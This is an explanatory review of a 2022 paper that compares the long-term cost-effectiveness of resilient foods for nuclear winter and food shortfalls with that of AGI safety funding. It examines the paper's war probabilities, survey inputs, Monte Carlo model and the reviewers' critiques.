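# Resilient foods versus AGI safety: the 2022 cost-effectiveness comparison by Denkenberger, Sandberg, Tieman and Pearce

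## What the paper compares and what it concludes

Resilient foods are foods that people can produce with little or no sunlight, such as mushrooms grown on dead wood. They are meant to keep people alive if a nuclear winter, supervolcanic eruption or asteroid impact dims sunlight for years and ruins harvests. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) concludes that a dollar spent preparing such foods probably protects more of humanity's long-term future than a further dollar spent on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do all human tasks at least as well as people. The paper's model puts the probability between 84% and 99%, depending on whose estimates it uses and how much money resilient foods have already received. The researchers add that the true confidence should be considerably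 lower, because nobody can forecast the far future well.

The paper measures benefit as a percentage of humanity's long-term potential, the total value that its future could reach. On that scale, even billions of deaths matter little by themselves compared with a lasting loss, such as extinction, a collapse from which civilization never recovers, or survival under entrenched tyranny or worse values.

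### Food without sunlight

The authors' main case is a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia. Smoke from burning cities would block the sun for five to ten years, and harvests would fail even in countries that no bomb had hit. Most of the world's infrastructure and industry, which many resilient foods depend on, would still work. Factories can break wood fibre down into sugar. Certain bacteria live on natural gas or hydrogen, and people can eat the protein-rich cells; companies already grow the kind that lives on natural gas for fish feed. Seaweed needs some light, but it tolerates cold and dimness and takes up no farmland. Simple greenhouses in the tropics might also stay productive. The authors estimate that these sources together have the technical potential to supply everyone's calories several times over, but that estimate doesn't cover how fast the plants could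 be built.

The paper also covers a milder scenario, the 10% shortfall, in which the world suddenly loses about a tenth of its food production. A regional nuclear war, a new crop disease, or extreme weather in several major farming regions at once could cause one. Food prices would rise beyond what the poor could afford, even though the world could in theory absorb the loss by wasting less food and feeding less of it to animals.

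The authors reject storing enough food in advance as far too expensive, because it would take five to ten years of food for everybody on Earth. The world holds about half a year's supply. By one estimate they cite, if the sun stayed blocked for five years and people had only those stocks, roughly 90% of those who survived the war itself would starve. (The estimate assumes that trade continues and that there is no aid, migration or further conflict.) Buying the extra food quickly would also raise prices and leave millions more people malnourished now, while buying it slowly would leave the world exposed for years. Joshua Pearce, one of the four authors, said of a household's own store, "think bedroom size, not just a closet", in *Bacterial Slime* (2014), a Michigan Tech news article.

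### Why AGI safety is the yardstick

AGI safety is research meant to stop AGI from causing human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The people who study and fund work on these existential risks already ranked AGI safety first, and generally ranked asteroids, climate change and pandemics lower. Denkenberger and his colleagues therefore reasoned that resilient foods might deserve the highest priority if they did better than AGI safety.

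The team also had a more practical reason for the comparison with AGI safety, which they had given a year earlier: fractions of the long-term future per dollar are hard to interpret without a familiar cause for comparison. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) applied the same method to solar storms, electromagnetic pulses and cyberattacks that shut down power grids. Its two sets of inputs gave about 88% and 50% confidence that the last dollar of $30 million spent preparing for such a loss would do more good than a dollar spent on AGI safety, and about 99% confidence that the next dollar would.

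### The authors and the earlier work

David Denkenberger, of the University of Alaska Fairbanks, co-founded the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a nonprofit that researches resilient foods. Ross Tieman also worked there. Anders Sandberg was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Pearce is an engineer at Western University in Canada. The authors disclose their ties to resilient-food research and note that two of the four have also published on AGI safety. The ties matter because ALLFED had done nearly all the work in the field until then and would be an obvious recipient of new money.

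Pearce has been part of this line of work since its beginning. In *Feeding Everyone No Matter What*, Denkenberger and Pearce (2014) asked whether everyone could still eat for five years after agriculture failed completely. They considered five catastrophes that destroy crops, among them super-weeds and super-pathogens, and three that block the sun. Pearce told Michigan Tech that there were two main ways to produce food. One is to grow bacteria on fossil fuels, then eat the bacteria or feed them to rats and insects that people can eat. The other, which Pearce thought easier, is to use wood to feed mushrooms, beetles or, once the wood has partly rotted, even cattle. The book set politics and poverty aside. "We looked purely at technical viability", Pearce said, so the book supports the claim that feeding everyone is possible but provides little evidence of how likely it is.

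Two years later, Denkenberger and Pearce (2016) estimated the cost of saving lives with alternate foods, the older name for resilient foods, in *Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Alternate Food to Address Agricultural Catastrophes Globally*. They assumed a risk of about 1% a year of a 10% food shortfall, with an expected toll of about 500 million lives. Their upper bound for the cost of preparation was $400 per life saved, and they estimated that each day of delay would lose between 100 and 40,000 expected lives. *Cost-effectiveness of interventions for alternate food in the United States* (Denkenberger and Pearce, 2017) assumed a chance of about 0.3% a year of full-scale nuclear war and a 20% chance that such a war would cause mass starvation in the United States. The 2016 figures concern people alive today, while the 2022 paper also estimates how preparation would affect the long-term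 future, which is much harder.

Pearce supplied few of the numbers needed for that step, and none of them alone. One version of the 2022 model takes two inputs from the 2016 paper: the cost of preparation and the number of years for which it stays useful. The other inputs on the food side came from Denkenberger, Sandberg and a survey of eight risk researchers. Two of the eight also co-wrote the paper, which does not name them. The results are therefore not Pearce's personal forecasts about nuclear war or AI.

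### How the model works

Nobody knows the yearly chance of a nuclear war or how much of the future would be lost in one, so Denkenberger and colleagues use a range for each uncertain quantity to avoid false precision. They run a Monte Carlo model, a computer program that draws one value at random from every range, calculates the result for that combination, and repeats the process, in this case up to 32,000 times. They can then calculate the average result and see how widely the results vary.

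The model has two halves. For resilient foods, the core of the calculation is:

gain per dollar = (yearly chance of the catastrophe × share of long-term potential lost × share of that loss averted × years of protection) ÷ cost of preparation

The program does this once for nuclear war and once for the 10% shortfall, and adds the results. Sandberg's average inputs for nuclear war are a 0.5% yearly chance of war, a 7% loss of humanity's long-term potential if one occurs, and a 20% reduction of that loss. Multiplied together, these give 0.007% of humanity's potential saved for each year of protection. Over 75 years, at a cost of $40 million, that comes to about 0.013% per million dollars.

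The AGI half estimates how much one more safety researcher would reduce the risk, then divides that reduction by the cost of the researcher's career. The authors adapted it from earlier work by the Oxford Prioritisation Project, a research group, and by Owen Cotton-Barratt and Daniel Dewey.

The comparison uses two versions of the resilient-food half. Denkenberger chose the inputs for the Survey model, partly from the survey, and Sandberg alone chose those for the Expert model. In a review posted with the preprint of *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes*, an anonymous evaluator for The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, objected that the Expert model was really just another survey, with one respondent. The evaluator also suspected that Sandberg had seen the Survey model's results first. In *Authors' response to Unjournal evaluations*,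 Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2023) replied that Sandberg had not seen the Survey model's parameters, though they granted that people in so small a field may all start from the same few influential estimates. The objection about a single respondent still stands, and because both versions share one AGI half, an error there would shift both results in the same direction.

### The results

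Cost-effectiveness depends heavily on whether one measures the average or the marginal dollar. The average benefit per dollar is the total benefit of a whole budget, here about $100 million, divided by its size. The marginal dollar is the next one spent. If the best opportunities are funded first, the next dollar does more good than the average, and the hundred-millionth does less. The authors assume logarithmic returns, under which the value of the next dollar is proportional to one divided by the money already spent. Less than $1 million had gone to resilient foods by then, so the next dollar looks extremely cost-effective. The use they have in mind for it is making sure that national leaders would hear about these foods in a crisis, which costs very little and might help even without any new technology.

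On the AGI safety side, the comparison always uses the next dollar given to the field after it has received $3 billion.

| Dollar spent on resilient foods | Survey model: times as cost-effective as AGI safety | Survey model: confidence | Expert model: times as cost-effective as AGI safety | Expert model: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next dollar now | 400 | 98% | 100 | 99% |
| Average over $100 million | 20 | 92% | 10 | 97% |
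| 100 millionth dollar | 6 | 84% | 4 | 93% |

"Confidence" here is the probability, within the model, that resilient foods come out ahead of AGI safety by any amount. The multiples compare the two averages. The Survey model has larger multiples but lower confidence because its ranges are wider. Its optimistic estimate of the gain per dollar (the 95th percentile) is about 1,000 times its pessimistic one (the 5th), compared with about 30 times in the Expert model. A few draws with enormous gains raise the Survey average, but AGI safety comes out ahead in many others, which lowers the confidence. The authors consider the confidence figures more robust than the multiples, and the "400 times" figure is the most fragile number in the table.

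The two versions' results are also less consistent than they appear in the table. Having preparations in place a year sooner is worth on average 0.2% of humanity's long-term potential in the Survey model and 0.008%, about 25 times less, in the Expert model. The final multiples are close largely because Sandberg assumed that preparation stays useful for about 75 years instead of 20, and costs half as much. The 10% shortfall also contributes about as much as nuclear war in the Survey model, but only about a hundredth as much in the Expert model. The similar multiples are therefore weaker evidence than they would be if Denkenberger and Sandberg had reached them by similar routes.

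To test how easily the result could be reversed, the authors moved inputs to the pessimistic ends of their ranges until AGI safety came out ahead. This took three inputs at once in the Survey model and five in the Expert model. They ran this test only for the next dollar spent now, where resilient foods start with a lead of 400 or 100 times. A lead of 4 or 6 times would presumably be easier to reverse.

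The paper's figures contain some discrepancies, but these don't change whether resilient foods or AGI safety comes out as more cost-effective. For the 100 millionth dollar in the Expert model, the text gives 3 and the table gives 4. The preprint's abstract gives 86% and 99% for the Survey model and 95% and 99% for the Expert model, but the table matches the abstract of the accepted manuscript, which Oxford's archive holds as *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (2022). The text has a larger error for the next dollar, which it puts at 5 times the average in the Survey model and 3 times in the Expert model. The table implies 20 and 10 times, which is what logarithmic returns produce.

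### What the authors do not claim

The percentages hold only if the model's structure and ranges are sound. *Long Term Cost-effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes* states this repeatedly and identifies its largest uncertainty as theoretical, meaning uncertainty about whether anyone can predict an action's effects on the far future at all. The summary on ALLFED's own web page for the paper reports "a confidence of at least 84%" and concludes that resilient foods should be a top priority. The caveat appears only in the abstract below the summary.

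The authors also don't ask anyone to take money away from AGI safety. In a 2023 response signed by all four, they explain that they chose the comparison to show the merit of resilient foods and attract further investment in them. They had already written in the paper that both causes deserve more funding. They did, however, want most of the $100 million for resilient foods spent within a few years. That would have temporarily made the resilient foods budget larger than the AGI safety budget, which they put at about $10 million a year. They wanted the money spent quickly because a nuclear war could happen at any time and funders could already hire experts on the individual foods.

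The case for funding resilient foods does not depend on their being more cost-effective than AGI safety either. Existential-risk funders also pay for work on engineered pandemics and asteroid impacts, and both are much less cost-effective than resilient foods in the published estimates that the paper cites, although the authors describe the pandemic estimate as very conservative.

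## How much of the long-term future a food catastrophe would cost

The value of preparing for a food catastrophe depends first on how often such catastrophes happen and how much of humanity's long-term potential each one would destroy. Denkenberger and colleagues could draw on decades of history to estimate the chance of nuclear war, but for the lasting loss they had only the judgment of at most nine people (Sandberg and the eight who answered their survey).

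### The chance of a war or a shortfall

The chance of a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia is about 0.6% a year in the Survey model and about 0.5% in the Expert model. The first figure goes back to Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), who estimated how likely one side was to launch in the mistaken belief that it was under attack. They used a fault tree, a diagram of the failures that would have to coincide, and their 90% range was 0.02% to 7% a year. Data on false alarms were scarce. Between 1977 and 1983 the US military held 43 to 255 "missile display conferences" a year, but at most two "threat assessment conferences", a more serious stage of alert.

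Denkenberger used that range unchanged in a 2017 model and again in *Cost-Effectiveness of Foods for Global Catastrophes* (2018), a forum post that invited criticism before publication. One reader objected that 7% a year means a war every 14 years, which is hard to believe after 75 years without one, even as an upper bound. Denkenberger agreed that accounting for the historical record would cut off the top of the range. He had kept the range because the 2013 study left out deliberate attacks, accidental explosions and wars involving China, and he doubted that a correction would change the overall conclusion much.

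The 2022 paper makes the correction. Denkenberger and colleagues fitted a beta distribution, a curve for quantities between 0 and 1, to the 2013 range. Such a curve has two parameters, *a* and *b*. Its mean is *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*), and each year without a war adds 1 to *b*. They began with 0.61 and 30.19, a mean of about 2%, and added the 47 years since the US warning system came into use in 1975:

0.61 ÷ (0.61 + 30.19 + 47) ≈ 0.8% a year

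The program then repeats the calculation for up to 49 more years of peace and averages the results, which gives 0.6%. Sandberg started from 0.7% and averaged over 149 years. The paper presents the 0.7% as the result of 77 years without nuclear war, but a calculation that starts by treating every probability as equally likely gives about 1.3%. Denkenberger had explained in 2018 that Sandberg got a number of about that size and then adjusted it down to 0.7%.

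In a review for The Unjournal, cost-effectiveness analyst Alex Bates wrote that the paper was missing an important statistic, the chance that no nuclear war happens while the preparations remain useful. Bates considered it important because the money would then do nothing against nuclear winter. A rough calculation from the paper's inputs gives a chance of nearly 90% over the Survey model's 20 years and about two-thirds over Sandberg's 75.

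Denkenberger and his colleagues regard their probabilities of nuclear war as a lower bound, since the Survey model counts only mistaken launches and both models assume that every peaceful year makes war less likely. War may currently be becoming more likely. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, an article for the Arms Control Association, argues that the danger has risen steeply since 2017. Other estimates are lower than the paper's. Denkenberger and Pearce used 0.3% a year in 2017. In August and September 2023, forecasters on Metaculus, a website that pools many people's predictions, gave a 32% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in an attack before 2050, and an 11% chance that, if so, attackers would detonate at least 1,000. These forecasts imply a little over 0.1% a year for a very large war between any countries, about a quarter of the paper's figure. Nearly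 all the benefit of resilient foods in the Expert model comes from nuclear war scenarios, so cutting the probability of war to a quarter would erase their lead over AGI safety for the 100 millionth dollar. For the next dollar, resilient foods would still be well ahead.

The mean estimate of the yearly chance of a 10% food shortfall is 3% in the Survey model and 0.9% in the Expert model. Denkenberger and Pearce had used about 1% in 2016. A British government study put the chance of extreme weather hitting farms on several continents at about 1% a year and rising, and the Survey model's higher estimate also allows for other causes. The 10% category includes any loss between 3% and 30% of world output, and Denkenberger and colleagues note that no loss that large has occurred in the past half-century. If the yearly chance had been 3%, the chance of fifty years without such a loss would have been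 about 22%. At 0.9% a year, it would have been about 64%. The record therefore fits the Expert model better, though it doesn't rule out the Survey model's estimate. Denkenberger and colleagues lowered their estimate of the chance of nuclear war to reflect decades without one, but they made no such adjustment for the shortfall.

### Whether a nuclear war would ruin harvests

A distant nuclear war ruins harvests only if its fires lift enough soot above the weather, where rain can't wash it out. Scientists have argued about this since the 1980s, and Ross observes that their views tend to vary with where they work. Researchers at universities and civilian agencies mostly expect severe cooling, while those at Livermore and Los Alamos, the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, mostly don't. Ross believes that the laboratories benefit from an aggressive nuclear posture, but adds that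 neither side has been politically neutral.

Congress asked for an independent review, which the National Academies published as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee found that many earlier studies had assumed wars with tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, which no longer reflects the world's stockpiles, and that some had assumed a country would fire its whole arsenal, when about half is more likely. Its own largest scenario uses 2,000 warheads. Most studies find that a lot of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the whole planet, but their results conflict on whether the soot would get there. Nobody knows well how much of a modern city would burn, how rubble burns, how much black carbon the fires would emit or how quickly rain would remove it.

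The committee did no modelling of its own and declined to connect any size of war to a particular outcome. It wrote that researchers cannot yet link specific wars quantitatively to "precise societal outcomes". Each step from detonation to famine adds uncertainty, which the committee judged greatest for the fires and the human response. A United Nations panel is due to publish its own study in 2027.

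The 2022 paper hardly reflects this dispute. It mentions that a war between India and Pakistan might cool the world by about 1.5°C, but the Los Alamos study it cites for that figure concluded that significant cooling from such a war was highly unlikely. Critics reply that the study simulated smoke without water vapour, which releases heat as it condenses and carries smoke higher. The effect on crops is also uncertain because, according to *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, crop models are not calibrated for the dim light of a nuclear winter, and ALLFED and Pennsylvania State University are still running growth-chamber trials to fill that gap.

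Denkenberger had taken the dispute into account earlier. When the reader who objected to the 7% also raised the Los Alamos study, Denkenberger replied that one camp puts the chance of nuclear winter after a full-scale war near 100% and the other puts it near zero. His own simulation gave about a 20% chance of losing nearly all crops in current growing areas. The figure is that low mainly because attackers might target missiles and industry. He thought the chance would be closer to 50% if they aimed to kill as many people as possible.

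### From a chain of probabilities to a single number

In his 2017 model Denkenberger counted one route to lasting loss, in which civilization collapses and never recovers. He multiplied three probabilities:

- that agriculture collapses after a full-scale war (6% to 40%);
- that civilization is then lost (45% to 85%);
- that it never recovers (0.3% to 30%).

The averages of these ranges are roughly 18%, 63% and 8%, which multiply to a loss of about 1% of the long-term future per war. The evidence was thin. For the second step, Denkenberger asked about twenty people at two conferences, and for the third he adjusted his own impression of an oral poll of about twenty more. He did give reasons why recovery might fail: survivors would lack easily reached fossil fuels and minerals, the climate might be less stable than it has been for the past 10,000 years, and people might have lost the trust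 that large societies need. A reader who disagrees with any step can change its number and recalculate the loss.

A year later Denkenberger replaced the chain with a single estimate from a survey. It also covers trajectory change, a lasting turn for the worse without extinction or permanent collapse. The trauma of a catastrophe might make global totalitarianism or further catastrophes more likely, for example, or leave people with worse values that they then build into AGI. The 2022 paper kept this approach. Here is how the losses and the results moved, with the 2022 figures taken from the Survey model:

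| | 2017 | 2018 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss from a full-scale nuclear war | about 1% | 17% | 42% |
| Average loss from a 10% shortfall | about 0.1% | 5% | 13% |
| Next dollar: times as cost-effective as AGI safety | 60 | 300 | 400 |
| Average over $100 million: times as cost-effective | 3 | 15 | 20 |
| 100 millionth dollar: times as cost-effective | 0.5 | 3 | 6 |

In the 2017 estimate, the 100 millionth dollar did only half as much good as a dollar for AGI safety. Denkenberger wrote in 2018 that the multiples had improved largely because he now assigned the catastrophes a greater long-term impact. He had decided to count more kinds of harm and had asked seven people how large they were, but no new finding about food or nuclear war was behind the reversal. The multiples rose even though changes to the AGI half had doubled the estimated value of AGI safety money.

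Counting permanent damage from wars that don't end civilization is reasonable in principle, since a model that leaves it out will understate the loss. But the 42% is hard to reconcile with Denkenberger's own estimate that only about 20% of full-scale wars would wipe out agriculture. Even if every such collapse destroyed the entire future, that would account for only 20 of the 42 percentage points. The remaining wars, in which at least some normal farming continues, would still have to destroy more than a quarter of humanity's potential on average. Perhaps the respondents thought nuclear winter much more likely than Denkenberger did, or perhaps they feared tyranny and bad values more than famine. They gave only one total, so their reasons are unknown.

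Writers on recovery have mostly been more hopeful. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000 over the next century. If wars were as frequent as Sandberg assumes, that would mean losing roughly a quarter of 1% of the future per war. Luisa Rodriguez, in a series of analyses of nuclear war and collapse, thought it very unlikely that a collapse would lead directly to extinction. William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), expected civilization to recover, though with less confidence if easily reached fossil fuels had run out. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (2019) classes nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk but not an existential one. These judgments mostly concern extinction and failed recovery, and Ord treats separately how a great war could worsen other risks. They support a loss from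 collapse close to the 2017 figure, so almost all of the 42% would have to come from trajectory change.

Sandberg's average of 7% for nuclear war is easier to defend than the survey's 42%, but the range behind it, 5% to 10%, is very narrow for a quantity nobody has observed.

The two versions differ far more on the 10% shortfall, where the average loss is 0.03% in Sandberg's version and 13% in the survey's, about 400 times as much. Denkenberger and colleagues point out that Sandberg's figures would make sense if lasting harm grows much faster than immediate damage. They compare the survey's figure with an estimate of about 20% from 80,000 Hours, a group that ranks global problems, but that estimate was for extreme climate change over a century. Denkenberger's intuition in 2018 was between Sandberg's view and the survey results.

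### Who answered the survey

ALLFED sent the survey to 32 researchers, and only a quarter replied. Four of the respondents were affiliated with ALLFED, though the paper doesn't say whether the four include its two co-authors. The introduction to the questions listed only ways a catastrophe could make the future worse. Respondents then had to estimate "the reduction in the potential of humanity" from a nuclear war "if there had been no ALLFED". The wording gave them no obvious way to express the view that a war might also do some lasting good, for instance by turning people against nuclear weapons.

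Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledged most of this. They expected ALLFED members to overstate both the harm of nuclear war and the benefit of resilient foods, and to understate their uncertainty. They defended the survey by arguing that including more perspectives than their own would balance out individual biases. But biases balance out only if they point in different directions, and nearly all the ones they list favour resilient foods.

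Bates thought that the authors had treated a badly run survey as part of the unavoidable uncertainty about the far future. Bates proposed rerunning the results without the replies from authors and ALLFED affiliates, or printing all eight answers. Bates also objected to the paper's ranges, which present the lowest of eight answers as the "5th percentile" although one answer in eight is about the 13th. In their published response, the authors explain that the program picks one of the eight answers at random in each run, but they don't take up the proposal to leave out the interested parties.

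A further problem is visible only when the 2018 and 2022 versions are set side by side. In 2018 Denkenberger had seven replies from 31 people, his own among them, with a mean loss of 17% from nuclear war. In 2022 there were eight replies from 32 people and the mean was 42%. The numbers suggest the same survey with one more respondent, but that can't be the whole story. Seven answers with a mean of 17% add up to 119, and eight with a mean of 42% add up to 336, so the newcomer would have had to answer 217%. Even an answer of 100% would have raised the mean to only 27%. (The rise for the 10% shortfall, from 5% to 13%, is possible with one new answer of about 69%.)

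Some of the original seven may have revised their answers, or different people may have replied. The calculation may also have changed. The 2018 post reports some of its results as "means of the distributions", whereas the 2022 model uses the raw answers, and the mean of a fitted distribution can differ from the mean of the answers it was fitted to. Neither the paper nor the authors' response to The Unjournal mentions the earlier 17%. One version of the model includes the individual answers, so the authors could presumably say what changed.

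Using the 2018 losses in the 2022 Survey model, with no other changes, would lower the multiples by about 60% but still leave resilient foods ahead of AGI safety. The 100 millionth dollar spent on resilient foods would be two to three times as cost-effective as AGI safety instead of six times, and the next dollar about 160 times instead of 400. Denkenberger may have preferred lower figures. In the 2018 post he wrote that his own answers were generally close to the survey's median, and that the means therefore made resilient foods look more cost-effective than he thought they were.

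### Discounting and cluelessness

All these losses count in full, however far in the future they fall. Economists normally apply a discount rate, which gives later costs and benefits less weight. Denkenberger and colleagues cite the longtermist view that the rate should be close to zero, because a person's welfare matters equally whenever that person lives. Bates replied that this argument removes only one component of the discount rate, and that costs, and probably benefits, still need discounting for other reasons. Bates added that most economics editors would reject a paper that looked so far ahead without exploring discounting, and that exploring it might reverse the conclusion. Denkenberger and colleagues answered only that this would be valuable future work.

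Discounting the future is a bigger problem for the paper's measure of benefit than for its ranking of the two causes. Even at 1% a year, a benefit a thousand years away keeps only about one twenty-thousandth of its weight, so a percentage of humanity's long-term potential is no longer a useful measure for either cause. Deaths in the coming decades would then dominate the comparison, and the paper estimates that resilient foods save present lives more cheaply than AGI safety does.

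Denkenberger and colleagues give more weight to the doubt that anyone can predict effects on the far future, which philosophers call cluelessness. In simple cluelessness, an action has countless random side effects, which we can perhaps ignore because we have no reason to expect more good ones than bad. In complex cluelessness, we have reasons to expect both good and bad effects but no good way to weigh them. For example, a nuclear war might discredit militarism for centuries, or it might put generals in charge everywhere. Denkenberger and colleagues accept that complex cluelessness applies to their subject and that their percentages don't measure it.

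Denkenberger and his colleagues also cite the philosopher Christian Tarsney's argument that, over millions or billions of years, rare events that nobody can now imagine may overwhelm the effects of anything achieved today. The case for trying to influence the far future would then depend on giving some weight to unlikely but enormously valuable outcomes. They left out the possibility that either cause does net harm, because they saw no reason to think one was more likely to do so than the other. Bates noted that the model could therefore rank resilient foods first even if funding them were a bad idea, as long as funding AGI safety were a worse one. Denkenberger and his colleagues suggest a future model that looks less than 1,000 years ahead, which would avoid some of the guesswork about the value of the far future.

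## What 100 million dollars of preparation would achieve

Preparing for a catastrophe is a poor use of charitable money if it makes little difference, even if the catastrophe could destroy much of humanity's future. Denkenberger and colleagues expect preparation to make a large difference. In their Survey model, they estimate that it would cost an average of $80 million and avert 30% of the lasting harm from a full-scale nuclear war, compared with $40 million and 20% in their Expert model. They have since conceded that these cost estimates are probably too low.

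### What the money buys

The money would pay for planning, research and development before any catastrophe. Planners would work out how to reach national leaders in a crisis, researchers would find out how fast production could grow, and engineers would build pilot plants. For example, the paper suggests planning how factories that grow bacteria for fish feed could switch to making human food. Governments and companies would have to pay for full-scale production once the catastrophe began, and the model excludes that spending.

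The Survey model's cost range, $26 million to $190 million, comes from the 2016 estimate for a 10% shortfall. Denkenberger and colleagues assume that the same work would prepare the world for nuclear winter. To show that the range is reasonable, they compare it with CGIAR, the network of research centres largely responsible for the green revolution, which received $7.1 billion over 30 years. CGIAR had to breed new strains of several staple crops, whereas companies are already developing several resilient foods. They therefore think a fairer comparison is one of CGIAR's 15 centres, which cost $20 million to $50 million a year each. They also note that a pilot plant for a new chemical process costs about $10 million on average. At that price, eight pilot plants would use up the Survey model's budget.

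The budget apparently doesn't cover training. In *Speedrun*, a quick investigation for the research group Rethink Priorities, Marie Buhl (2023) lists ALLFED's cost estimates as $1 million to $30 million for planning, $10 million to $100 million each for research and for development, and $10 billion to $100 billion for training. Planning, research and development together come to roughly the Survey model's figure.

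### How much harm it would avert

Survey respondents estimated that spending roughly $100 million on preparation would avert an average of 30% of the harm from a nuclear war, with a range of 3% to 90%. Sandberg's range is 10% to 50%. For the 10% shortfall, both versions use an average of 30%. Respondents also thought that ALLFED's work so far, which had cost less than $1 million, would avert 4% of the harm from a nuclear war, while Sandberg estimated 0.4%. According to the paper, this work could help because people who already know about resilient foods might get word to leaders, or officials might find the dozen or so papers on the subject.

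The survey's estimate that resilient foods would avert 30% of the loss from a nuclear war looks high, because food can only avert harm caused by hunger. Respondents put the average loss at 42% of humanity's potential, so averting 30% of it means saving about 13 percentage points. If agriculture collapsed in only about 20% of such wars, as Denkenberger had estimated, resilient foods would have to save the entire future in almost two-thirds of those cases. The requirement is slightly lower because partial crop failures would cause hunger too, and Buhl thinks hunger could plausibly make totalitarianism more likely, but it is still a lot to expect from planning and a few pilot plants.

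Multiplying the Survey model's published averages together shows what they imply for nuclear war. (This is rough arithmetic on the averages, and the result does not appear in the paper.)

0.006 a year × 20 years × 0.42 lost × 0.30 averted × 0.96 for moral hazard ≈ 0.015

Preparation would therefore save about 1.5% of humanity's long-term potential. Dividing that by $80 million gives 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ per dollar. This is well within the paper's range for the Survey model, which also counts the 10% shortfall, of 2 × 10⁻¹² to 2 × 10⁻⁹. But 1.5% is about 15 times Toby Ord's estimate of the total existential risk from nuclear war over the next century, although Ord counts a war's effect on other risks separately.

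### Whether a backup plan would make war more likely

The factor of 0.96 is a deduction for moral hazard, the possibility that a food backup plan would make nuclear war more likely or more intense. Denkenberger and colleagues doubt that anyone deciding whether to launch would think much about hunger in neutral countries. They are more concerned that leaders who no longer feared a global famine might keep more weapons, because Mikhail Gorbachev said that studies predicting nuclear winter were one reason for cutting the Soviet arsenal.

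Denkenberger and his colleagues estimate the moral hazard effect from the end of the Cold War. Arsenals shrank by about 20% while the Cold War was going on, which they think cut the potential damage by only about 10%, because the least important weapons were aimed at less populated places. The expected death toll had risen from hundreds of millions to billions, or by roughly 1,000%. Dividing 10% by 1,000% gives 0.01, so they conclude that moral hazard would reduce the benefit of preparation by about 1%. The Survey model uses 4% to allow for uncertainty, while Sandberg uses 0.4% because the Soviet Union was also going bankrupt. The deductions for the 10% shortfall are smaller, at 2% and 0.04%, because many of its causes have nothing to do with war.

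A reader of one of Denkenberger's earlier forum posts thought the danger was greater. The reader argued that if nuclear deterrence depends on mutual destruction being certain, countries might respond to better food security by building more or deadlier weapons until the threat was as bad as before. Denkenberger replied that being able to kill half of an enemy's population is enough of a deterrent. He considered missile shields more dangerous because they could make a first strike attractive.

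The calculation does not account for moral hazard, the possibility that preparation would lead leaders to take more risks in a crisis. This effect would have to be strong to cancel the benefit, unless preparation works badly. If preparation averts 30% of the harm from each war, wars would have to become about 43% more likely to raise the expected harm to what it would have been without preparation. With Sandberg's figure of 20%, they would have to become 25% more likely. If preparation averts only 3% of the harm, wars becoming about 3% more likely would cancel the benefit.

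### The $86 million objection

Bates thought it "prima facie absurd" that $86 million could avert about 40% of the impact of a full-scale nuclear war. (The paper's averages are $80 million and 30%, which hardly changes the point.) As Bates understood the model, the money pays to invent a food, which people can then produce whenever needed. On this reading, the model leaves out the cost of spreading the knowledge and of the raw materials. It also assumes that distribution chains are certain to survive the war and that an industry ready to take over from farming already exists.

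Denkenberger and colleagues replied that their estimate covers only work done before a disaster, and that this work would make spending afterwards much lower than it would be with stored food alone. They agreed that the published cost was "likely low" and said they now thought it would be higher, but they didn't give a new figure.

Denkenberger had estimated spending after a disaster in a comment on Nuño Sempere's *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* (2021). Without resilient foods, people would spend about $90 trillion on stored food and only about 10% would survive. With resilient foods at $2.50 per dry kilogram, 97% would survive and spending would be about $20 trillion. This is a good argument that the world could afford to produce the food, but it doesn't resolve Bates's question about whether damaged supply chains could make and deliver it.

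A higher cost alone would erase resilient foods' average lead over AGI safety only if the cost rose 20-fold in the Survey model and 10-fold in the Expert model. Lower effectiveness is the bigger threat to that lead, because it could easily coincide with a higher cost.

### Whether firms would do it anyway

Bates also questioned the economics of the 10% shortfall, in which the poor starve because food prices are high. Resilient foods can only help if producers can make them for less than the ordinary food still available costs. But producers would then earn enormous profits in a crisis, so firms would have good reason to develop these foods without charity. Since preparing for a 10% shortfall is also most of the preparation for nuclear winter, firms might prepare for both.

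The published response does not address this point, but Denkenberger had answered a related question years earlier, when a forum reader asked why sunless foods would be cheaper than farming more land. He explained that a 10% shortfall is more a shortage of animal feed than of human food. Gas-eating bacteria are already fed to fish. Processors could extract edible calories from crop residues, turn the remaining fibre into sugar and give what was left to animals. Cities could collect food waste for pigs. He thought crop residues alone could save or produce more than 10% of current food consumption.

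That answer shows cheap substitutes exist, but it also supports Bates's case, because farmers would switch to cheaper feed when grain is expensive without a charity telling them to. The market objection is less convincing for nuclear winter. A firm would have to invest now for an event that will probably not happen within its planning horizon, and it could hardly count on governments letting it keep the profits if it did. Denkenberger and colleagues note that the companies making protein from bacteria and sugar from wood fibre are not working on global catastrophes. If the market handled every 10% shortfall and no nuclear winters, the Survey model's benefit would fall by about half and the Expert model's would barely change.

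### What outsiders estimate

Sempere replaced some of the inputs in an earlier version of the model with his own. ALLFED's version gave about 95% confidence that the next dollar spent on resilient foods would do more good than a dollar spent on AGI safety, and about 60% for the 100 millionth dollar. Sempere got roughly 50% and 15%, though he thought the 15% was too low. After correcting a misreading of one input, he assumed that $50 million to $50 billion would avert up to 15% of the harm from a nuclear war, and that ALLFED's cheaper plan might achieve between a half and a tenth as much. He expected any plan to fail at least partly, perhaps because officials ignored or forgot it. He doubted that someone with $100 million in 1980, knowing only that a pandemic or financial crisis was coming, could have improved the outcome of COVID-19 or the 2008 crash by more than 10%. Denkenberger answered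 that governments had already spent billions on pandemic preparedness, but he could find nobody preparing to feed populations through a catastrophe lasting several years.

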